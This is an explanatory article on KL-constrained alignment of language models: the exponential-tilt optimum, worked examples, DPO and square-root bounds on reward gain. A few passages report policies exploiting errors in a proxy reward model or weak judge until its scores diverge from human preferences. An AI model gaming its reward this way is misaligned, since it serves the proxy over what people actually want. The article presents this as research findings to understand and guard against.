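# Exponentially tilted policies and the KL-constrained optimum: how much reward a language model can gain for a given distance from its base model

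## Reward, divergence and the base model

In language model alignment, the KL-constrained optimum is the policy with the highest expected reward among those within a given KL divergence (relative entropy) of a base model. The reward is a number that scores how good a response is, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. Developers who tune a chatbot on human preferences usually want a large increase in reward for a small divergence, and the optimum gives the largest increase possible at a given divergence. The optimum is exactly an exponential reweighting, or "tilt", of the base model, so this limit can be studied using probability distributions, without analysing how neural networks are trained.

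### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T):

π₀(y | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π₀(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

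If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given what precedes it, the model produces that answer with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses this product to treat the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each action is an entire response, and the number of possible responses is finite but enormous. The paper's model, a version of GPT-2, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length used in its style experiments.

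The base policy π₀, which many papers call the reference policy, is the model before alignment. Developers have usually trained it on web text and then fine-tuned it on written demonstrations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the fine-tuned model as a store of fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. With the prompt x held fixed, we can omit it and write π₀(y) for the base policy and π(y) for an aligned one.

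### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked people to compare responses instead. The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward r is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response has a 73% chance of being preferred if its reward is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher.

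In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted a reward model to summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, and trained it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the summary the labeller preferred and y_l the one rejected. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so the data don't determine the zero point, and the team set it so that human-written reference summaries had an average reward of zero. This choice doesn't affect the reward gain from alignment, which is also a difference in reward. The scale of the reward does matter when divergence is penalised in reward units.

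This training produces a proxy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the gold reward, which would reflect user preferences perfectly, from the proxy reward that a developer has. Stiennon and colleagues attributed the gap to their reward model's limited capacity and to its training on few comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. The model also had a measurable bias towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

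The labels can also fail to reflect what the designers wanted, in which case a reward model could fit them perfectly and still be wrong. Researchers on the same project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. In earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, one summariser copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, yet labellers preferred its output to the human-written summaries for 84% of articles. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

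### Measuring the distance from the base policy

The KL divergence of an aligned policy π from the base policy is

KL(π‖π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the response is under π than under π₀. The average is over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, use a toy model that makes the arithmetic easy. It has two equally likely responses, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. Suppose alignment raises the probability of the good response to 0.9. Then

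KL(π‖π₀) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Expected reward has gone from 0.5 to 0.9. Making the good response certain would bring the divergence to log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so gaining the last 0.1 of reward would add 0.325 nats, nearly as much as gaining the first 0.4 did.

Swapping the two policies changes the divergence, with KL(π₀‖π) equal to 0.511 nats in the same example. For this reason KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two directions has no limit. If π never gives the bad response, KL(π‖π₀) is 0.693 while KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, because the base policy still gives that response. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves the general version. If one distribution gives a set of responses probability a and a second gives it probability b, the divergence of the first from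 the second is at least a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b)), which for a > 0 goes to infinity as b goes to zero.

Alignment normally limits KL(π‖π₀), the direction that makes it cheap to abandon responses and expensive to promote rare ones. A policy can give up responses that make up half of the base policy's probability for as little as 0.693 nats. Taking a one-in-a-million response to near-certainty costs about 13.8. A response with zero probability under π₀ is out of reach at any finite budget. (The labels "forward" and "reverse" are a poor guide to direction, since papers disagree about which is which.)

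Because a response's probability is a product over tokens, the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum:

log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / π₀(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Averaging both sides over responses from π gives the chain rule, by which the divergence between whole responses equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising each step is therefore equivalent to penalising the full sequence, provided that later steps count as much as earlier ones. Training code uses this equivalence to apply the penalty at every token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

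Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens in their experiment on positive sentiment, or about 0.42 nats per token. By the chain rule, the same divergence per token over a thousand-token answer would add up to more than 400 nats.

Three other measures of divergence appear in the theory:

- Total variation, ½ Σ_y |π(y) − π₀(y)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses (0.4 in the example).
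- The chi-squared divergence, E_{y∼π₀}[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²], is the variance of the density ratio under the base policy (0.64).
- The Rényi divergence of order α, log E_{y∼π₀}[(π(y)/π₀(y))^α] / (α − 1), approaches KL as α tends to 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows (0.495 at α = 2).

### Two forms of the alignment problem

A designer can fix a KL budget Δ and ask for the most reward within it:

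maximise E_π[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ Δ

Or the designer can put a price λ on each nat and let the policy decide how many are worth buying:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why limiting KL to Δ and penalizing it with weight λ are the same problem. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of π, KL is convex, and the base policy strictly satisfies any positive limit. Under those conditions, Lagrange duality matches each Δ with a λ. In the two-response example, at a probability of 0.9, divergence rises at log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 nats per unit of reward, so reward rises at about 0.455 per nat. Setting λ = 0.455 therefore gives the same policy as setting Δ = 0.368. Limits above 0.693 nats don't constrain this model, so the matching λ is zero.

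In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ (written β in their paper and most others) but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted λ during training, by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above target and lowering it when it was below. In effect, they used the penalised form to solve the budgeted one. Developers also train on many prompts at once, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the budget as an average over prompts, so a policy can exceed it on some prompts if it stays far enough below it on others.

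### Why designers limit divergence

The first reason is to preserve the base model's existing abilities. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, through reinforcement learning. Without a KL term, the model improved strongly at chat but became substantially worse at mathematics. KL is only a proxy for retained ability, since it measures changes in probability regardless of which skills they affect.

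The second reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on responses of a certain kind and may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy near the outputs that the reward model was trained on. They also wanted it to preserve variety by discouraging the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer. When they weakened the penalty far enough, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

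Papers disagree about how much the KL penalty protects against a bad proxy reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls it "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a weak judge exploited its errors in similar ways with no penalty and at penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, so even the limiting effect was hard to see.

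### From melodies to language models

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained one network on existing melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to make a second network follow rules of music theory while retaining what the first had learned from real melodies. They applied the same method to text encodings of drug-like molecules. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is the penalised form with c in place of λ.

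Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then applied KL control to chatbots, using rewards inferred from people's reactions in conversation, such as the sentiment of their replies. A few months later, Ziegler and colleagues explicitly followed this work and combined the KL penalty with a large pretrained model and a reward learned from human comparisons. Using 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model to write descriptive continuations, which labellers preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues scaled the method to models of 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from demonstrations.

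The 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues also contains an early plot of reward against KL, which later became the standard picture in the field. In one experiment they used a sentiment classifier as the reward, so they knew the reward exactly and could estimate the best possible result at a given divergence by drawing many continuations from the base policy and reweighting them. Their trained policies fell well short of that curve after two million training episodes, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences they could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum. Beirami and colleagues say such curves are the customary way to compare alignment methods. Most of them show only how the methods rank against each other.

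### How far current training still uses the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty to a reference policy as of 2026. Practice varies more in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists removing the KL term as common practice. Its developers dropped the term to allow less restricted updates, and found that this led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. One plausible explanation is that many of their rewards came from checking mathematical answers or running test cases, which leaves less room for error in a proxy reward. However, they also trained on open-ended chat with a language model as judge, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

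*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, keeps the KL penalty in its objective but varies the strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses very similar settings to train specialist models, then merges more than ten of them by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from the final model to each specialist. These divergences pull the final model towards the specialists rather than towards a base policy.

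Even a training run with a KL penalty may not solve the penalised problem. Training code has to estimate KL from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the estimator in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is correct on average but gives a biased gradient when used as the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction for this bias.

The divergence still matters when a policy is trained without a penalty. The policy lies at some KL from its base policy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the best reward attainable at that KL is a ceiling for every method, including those that never optimise the penalised objective. In the two-response example the ceiling is easy to find, since only one policy achieves each level of reward. With 10¹¹³ possible responses, there are countless policies at the same divergence with different rewards, so finding the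 ceiling means finding the highest reward among them.

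## The optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the base model

A single formula picks out the best of these policies. For any penalty strength λ > 0, the penalised objective E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) has exactly one maximiser, the tilted policy:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_{y∼π₀}[exp(r(y)/λ)]

The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The partition function Z is the average weight under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. When λ is large, the weights are nearly equal and the policy stays close to π₀, but as λ shrinks, probability concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards.

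Comparing two responses removes Z from the formula:

π_λ(y₁) / π_λ(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ)

At λ = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e² ≈ 7.4. Responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the base policy. Kang (2026) shows in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if all rewards lie between −B and B, every density ratio lies between exp(−2B/λ) and exp(2B/λ).

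### Deriving the tilt

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_λ and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ · log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + λ · log Z

Now average both sides over responses from any policy π, and subtract λ · KL(π‖π₀). The terms in log π₀ cancel, which leaves

E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π_λ)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π_λ are the same. The objective's maximum is therefore λ · log Z, and only π_λ reaches it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and much of the surrounding theory from a slightly more general identity, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers.

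The identity also shows that every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly λ times its divergence from the optimal policy. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, λ = 0.455 gives a tilt that produces the good response 90% of the time, and the maximum is 0.455 × log 5 ≈ 0.7325. The base policy scores 0.5. Its shortfall of 0.2325 equals 0.455 times 0.511, its divergence from the tilt. A policy that always gives the good response scores 0.6845 and falls short by 0.048. Its expected reward is higher than the tilt's, but at this λ the added penalty for diverging further from the base model is larger than the gain in reward.

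The identity also holds when the policy is a neural network, which can't represent every distribution over responses. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the objective over a restricted set of policies means finding the member with the smallest KL(π‖π_λ). Training with a KL penalty is thus an attempt to match the target distribution π_λ. In Kang's version for many prompts, the average shortfall (which learning theorists call regret) is λ times the average divergence from the optimum.

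The derivation needs Z to be finite, a condition that *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) states explicitly. Z is always finite when the number of possible responses is finite, as it is for text of limited length. It can be infinite for models with continuous outputs and unbounded rewards.

The exponential form is also specific to KL. Moitra and colleagues compare it with a penalty on Wasserstein distance, which penalizes how far outputs move rather than how much their probabilities change. Their base distribution has two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, and their reward is highest at 2. With λ = 1, the KL tilt mainly reweights the humps, reducing the left one's share of the probability from half to about 11%. The optimum under the Wasserstein penalty instead shifts each point towards 2. For example, when λ = 0.15, an output at −2 moves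 to 0.

### Budgets and penalties trace the same curve

Suppose that the tilted policy π_λ has a divergence of exactly Δ. For any policy π within that budget, the identity gives

E_π[r(y)] = λ · log Z + λ · KL(π‖π₀) − λ · KL(π‖π_λ) ≤ λ · log Z + λΔ = E_{π_λ}[r(y)]

with equality only when π = π_λ. The tilt is therefore the unique solution of the budgeted problem as well. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, reach the same conclusion with a Lagrangian. Lowering λ from infinity towards zero traces the whole reward–KL frontier.

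*Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) cautions that this argument covers only budgets that equal some tilt's KL divergence from the base model, and that there may be budgets no tilt matches. With finitely many responses, the tilts match every budget from zero up to, but not including, log(1/π₀(best)), where π₀(best) is the base policy's total probability for the highest-reward responses. A policy can already reach the maximum reward at that limit, so a larger budget doesn't increase the reward.

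With many prompts, the designer can set one budget for the average divergence or a separate budget for each prompt. An averaged budget leads to a single λ for all prompts, while the divergence varies between them. A separate budget fixes the divergence for each prompt, and λ varies instead. Yang and colleagues define the budget prompt by prompt, but the reward–KL curves in experimental papers average reward and divergence over prompts.

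Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The base policy answers the first correctly 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If the KL divergence is limited to 0.368 nats on each prompt, the optimal policy raises the success rates to 90% and about 18%, an average of 54.0%. If the limit applies only to the average divergence, the optimal policy shifts divergence away from the second prompt, where the base model is weaker, and uses 0.476 nats on the first and 0.260 on the second. The success rates become 94.3% and 14.4%, and the average rises to 54.4%. Limiting only the average never lowers the best achievable average reward, because it permits every policy that the separate limits permit.

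### A worked example with three outcomes

Yang and colleagues use an example with three outcomes, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the base policy. The rewards are the logarithms of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9, or about −0.405, −2.197 and −1.504. The third outcome is the most probable under the base policy, but the first has the highest reward.

At λ = 1, the weight exp(r/λ) is just 2/3, 1/9 or 2/9. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.1333, 0.0333 and 0.1111, which add up to Z = 0.2778. Dividing by Z gives a tilted policy of (0.48, 0.12, 0.40). Its expected reward is

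0.48 × (−0.405) + 0.12 × (−2.197) + 0.40 × (−1.504) ≈ −1.060

and its divergence from the base policy is

0.48 · log(0.48/0.2) + 0.12 · log(0.12/0.3) + 0.40 · log(0.40/0.5) ≈ 0.221 nats

Halving λ squares each weight. The same steps then give the third row of the table.

| Penalty strength | Policy | Expected reward | Reward gain | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = ∞ (base policy) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | −1.492 | 0 | 0 |
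| λ = 1 | (0.48, 0.12, 0.40) | −1.060 | 0.432 | 0.221 |
| λ = 0.5 | (0.76, 0.03, 0.21) | −0.693 | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| λ → 0 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.405 | 1.087 | 1.609 |

The first 0.221 nats of KL divergence raise expected reward by 0.432, and the next 0.535 nats raise it by only 0.367. Yang and colleagues illustrate this example with a KL limit of 0.11 nats, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.41 and a policy of about (0.39, 0.16, 0.45).

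### How reward and divergence grow along the curve

The tilted policies form an exponential family, a type of distribution that statisticians have studied for decades, and its standard properties describe the shape of the frontier. Write s = 1/λ for the strength of the tilt. Differentiating log Z once with respect to s gives the expected reward under π_λ, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under π_λ:

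d(log Z)/ds = E_{π_λ}[r(y)]

d(E_{π_λ}[r(y)])/ds = Var_{π_λ}[r(y)]

Unless all rewards are equal, their variance is positive, so expected reward rises as the tilt strengthens. The rate of increase depends on how much rewards vary under the current policy. In the three-outcome example, the variance is 0.385 at the base policy, 0.440 at λ = 1 and 0.273 at λ = 0.5. It approaches zero as the probability of the first outcome approaches one.

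Since KL(π_λ‖π₀) = s · E_{π_λ}[r(y)] − log Z, the divergence grows at a rate of s times the variance. Dividing one rate by the other cancels the variance:

d(reward) / d(KL) = 1/s = λ

The slope of the frontier at any point is therefore the penalty strength λ that produces that point. As the allowed KL divergence grows, λ falls, so the frontier is concave and each extra nat adds less reward than the one before. In the table, the average gain between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 is 0.367/0.535 ≈ 0.69 of reward per nat, which lies between the two slopes, as expected. If a policy is optimal at λ = 0.1, another 0.01 nats will add about 0.001 of reward, whatever the model or task.

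### Policies with nearly the best reward

A policy could conceivably match the optimum's reward and divergence while behaving quite differently. Yang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen as long as λ is not too small. Let π_λ be the optimum for a budget of Δ, and let π be any policy within the budget whose expected reward is at most ε below the optimum's. Then

KL(π‖π_λ) ≤ ε/λ

The proof follows directly from the identity. The shortfall of π on the penalised objective is λ · KL(π‖π_λ), which equals the reward lost by using π instead of π_λ, minus λ times the unused KL budget. The lost reward is at most ε and the unused budget is not negative, so KL(π‖π_λ) is at most ε/λ.

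In the three-outcome example, the policy (0.49, 0.19, 0.32) has a divergence of 0.209 nats from the base policy, which is within the budget of 0.221. Its expected reward is 0.038 below that of the tilt at λ = 1, so by the lemma its divergence from the tilt is at most 0.038 nats. The actual divergence is 0.026 nats, which is smaller than the bound by the 0.012 nats of unused budget.

Yang and colleagues use the lemma to show that best-of-n sampling approaches the tilt for long sequences under certain assumptions. The lemma is weak when λ is small, because it divides by λ. Far along the frontier, where λ might be 0.01, a policy that falls 0.01 short in reward can be one nat from the optimum. Good performance on a reward–KL plot therefore does little to identify the policy that produced it in that region.

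### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Let p be the base policy's probability of success. The formulas then become simple, because the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/λ) and leaves everything else in proportion. The tilted policy succeeds with probability

μ = p · e^(1/λ) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/λ))

and its divergence from the base policy is

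KL(π_λ‖π₀) = μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

As μ approaches 1, this KL divergence approaches log(1/p). Raising a model's success rate from 1% to 100% therefore requires a divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model. Raising it to 50% requires 1.6 nats, and raising it to 90% requires 3.8.

The same λ can have very different effects on different problems. At λ = 0.455, the tilt raises a success rate of 50% to 90%, but it raises 10% only to 50% and 1% only to about 8%. Dymetman recommends specifying a target success rate instead and calculating λ from it. For a model that starts at 10%, a target of 90% requires λ ≈ 0.23. This calculation requires an estimate of the base policy's success rate, which can be obtained, for instance, by checking a batch of its samples.

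Without a KL penalty, the optimum is no longer unique. Every policy that is always correct has an expected reward of 1, including one that repeats a single correct answer for ever. A penalty breaks the tie, however small it is. If π* is the base policy conditioned on success (the distribution that results from discarding every wrong answer), then any policy π that is always correct satisfies

KL(π‖π₀) = log(1/p) + KL(π‖π*)

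so π* is the cheapest of them. Suppose p is 1% and one particular correct answer has a base probability of one in 100,000. Always giving that answer costs 11.5 nats, while π* costs 4.6 and earns the same reward. As λ goes to zero, the tilted policy converges to π*, which keeps the base policy's preferences among correct answers.

Dymetman cites several studies in which training reasoning models on right-or-wrong rewards improved their first attempt at a problem but reduced their chance of solving it in many attempts, sometimes to below that of the base model. The exact optimum can't reduce that chance, because it raises the success rate on every problem that the base policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The trained models must therefore have learned a different policy from the exact optimum.

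Dymetman attributes the loss to the limits of what a network can represent, and demonstrates it with a tiny model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine sequences. The base policy generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. Dymetman then trained a restricted policy whose third token could depend only on the second, so it could not reproduce π*. This policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that consist of one repeated token at λ = 0.2, and 97% on just one of those three at λ = 0.1. π* gives substantial probability to the other six correct sequences as well.

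The restriction explains only part of this collapse. A policy with the same restriction could have spread its probability over all three repeating sequences, with perfect accuracy and a smaller divergence from the base policy than if it produced only one of them. That policy would have scored higher on the penalised objective, so the last stage of the collapse was a failure of gradient ascent. Another of Dymetman's results supports this explanation. A policy without the restriction also collapsed when he trained it from the base policy at a small λ, and starting from a solution for a larger λ substantially reduced the problem. The experiment has only 27 possible sequences, so it shows how a collapse can happen but not how much each cause contributes in large models.

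### From Gibbs to Bayesian inference

The formula is much older than language models. In Josiah Willard Gibbs's statistical physics, the probability that a system in equilibrium is in a given state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Here, reward replaces negative energy and λ replaces temperature. More generally, log Z is the maximum over π of E_π[r(y)/λ] − KL(π‖π₀). This result is named after the probabilists Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, who used it to study rare events.

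Imre Csiszár approached the matter geometrically in 1975. His I-projection is the member of a set of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from a given one. If the set contains all policies with a certain expected reward, and π_λ is the tilt with that reward, then every π in the set satisfies

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_λ) + KL(π_λ‖π₀)

which resembles the theorem of Pythagoras. The tilt is therefore the cheapest way to reach any given level of reward. Control theorists derived the exponential form again in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman the researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered it for themselves. The optimal curve that Ziegler and colleagues estimated in 2019 by reweighting samples from their base model rested on the same formula.

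Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) is the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted policy at λ = 1 is the base policy conditioned on inoffensiveness. Halving λ squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent judge had also found the text inoffensive. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, a standard method of approximating a posterior with a simpler distribution.

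Korbak and colleagues argue from this that the method succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone produces a policy that outputs only the best-scoring text, even if the reward is perfectly accurate, whereas methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Their claim about the optimum is correct, but it is a weaker guide to actual training, which usually stops well before the optimum. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, dropped the KL term and still reported stable training.

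The Bayesian reading separates two ways alignment can fail. The target distribution may not express what people want, or the trained policy may not match the target. However, the reading gives little guidance on choosing λ, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It also did not explain why, in earlier experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

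*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a training method of the same name (DPO) that uses the formula in reverse, expressing the reward in terms of the policy. The derivation of the tilt began by writing the reward as λ · log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + λ · log Z. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is therefore optimal for some reward, and its density ratios determine that reward up to a constant. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) calls λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) the implicit reward.

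In practice the constant is the awkward part, since nobody can sum over 10¹¹³ responses to find Z. But the Bradley–Terry model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels from the difference. Substituting the implicit reward into the usual loss for a reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

−log σ( λ · log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − λ · log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)) )

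where y_w and y_l are again the preferred and rejected responses. A developer can minimise this directly on a set of comparisons, without training a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning.

The three-outcome example illustrates the inversion. At λ = 1, the tilted policy's log density ratios are 0.875, −0.916 and −0.223. Each exceeds the true reward by 1.281, which is −log Z. The first outcome's implicit reward is 1.099 higher than the third's, the same as the difference in true reward. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first outcome to the third 75% of the time.

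*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) notes that DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same solution when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data is unlimited, and the policy can represent the tilt. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) extends the equivalence to populations whose members have different preferences.

With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well DPO policies generalise beyond their training distribution, compared with policies that learn from an explicit reward. One reason for concern is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log density ratios. A policy can therefore reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one becomes less likely by a larger factor. The lost probability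 then moves to other responses, which may include ones that no labeller has compared.

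## Upper bounds on the reward a KL budget can buy

In early experiments, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's score rose approximately linearly with √KL during training, and the slope was roughly the same across model sizes when the same reward model scored them all. The KL penalty contributed little to this pattern because its strength was only 0.001. Even a divergence of 100 nats, more than the runs typically reached, lowered the reward by only 0.1 points.

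Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the reward that the policy was optimising, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats of KL). In both cases, the reward eventually grew roughly in line with √KL, but the curves bent at small divergences and a straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation.

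Bai and colleagues suggested that, for any small change to a policy, reward should grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They also guessed that the straight line this gives when reward is plotted against √KL might be an upper bound on reward. A square-root upper bound does exist if the base policy's rewards meet a certain condition, but a training curve can be straight on this plot and still lie far below the bound.

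### Why small changes produce a square root

Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + εg(y), where ε is small and g averages to zero under the base policy. The reward gain is then ε · Cov(g, r), while the KL divergence is approximately ε² · Var(g)/2. The gain is proportional to ε and the divergence to its square, so eliminating ε gives

reward gain ≈ ρ · √(2 · Var(r) · KL(π‖π₀))

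where ρ is the correlation between g and the reward under the base policy. Any method that moves steadily in a direction with positive ρ will therefore trace a straight line at first. The tilt has ρ = 1, the highest possible value. A method with ρ = 0.5 also produces a straight line, but with half the slope, and it needs four times the divergence to reach the same reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without increasing reward. Such changes lower ρ. The straightness of a training curve is thus poor evidence that training is near a limit, and the slope is much better evidence.

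Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived the optimum more precisely while studying how errors in a probability model affect a simulation, such as one of waiting times in a queue. The mathematical problem is the same. For a small budget Δ, the largest possible gain is

√(2 · Var(r) · Δ) + κ₃ · Δ / (3 · Var(r)) + smaller terms

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean under the base policy. The second term is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one. Lam's result requires only that rewards vary and that E_{π₀}[exp(s·r)] is finite for s near zero. The square root isn't peculiar to KL either: *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same growth for a whole class of smooth divergences.

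Bai and colleagues inferred from their straight lines that most of training stays in the region of small changes. This is hard to accept for whole responses, since a divergence of 10 nats means a typical response has become about 22,000 times as likely. It is more plausible for individual tokens, because 10 nats spread over 200 tokens is only 0.05 nats per token. If each token contributes separately to the reward, the argument can apply token by token. But rewards may not work this way, so an upper bound at large divergences needs a different proof.

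### A bound for every policy

The identity behind the tilted policy supplies one. It implies that no policy can score more than λ · log Z on the penalised objective. Subtracting the base policy's average reward, r̄, from both sides and rearranging gives

E_π[r(y)] − r̄ ≤ λ · KL(π‖π₀) + λ · log E_{π₀}[exp((r(y) − r̄)/λ)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality applied to the reward. It holds for every policy π and every λ > 0, including values of λ not used in training. The logarithm in the last term is the reward's log moment generating function at s = 1/λ. It depends only on the base policy and the reward, and it is large when the base policy produces unusually high rewards relatively often.

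A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its log moment generating function is at most s²σ²/2 for every s. A normal distribution with variance σ² meets this limit exactly. Substituting s = 1/λ into the inequality gives

reward gain ≤ λ · KL(π‖π₀) + σ²/(2λ)

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at λ = σ/√(2·KL), where each term equals σ·√(KL/2), and so

reward gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π₀))

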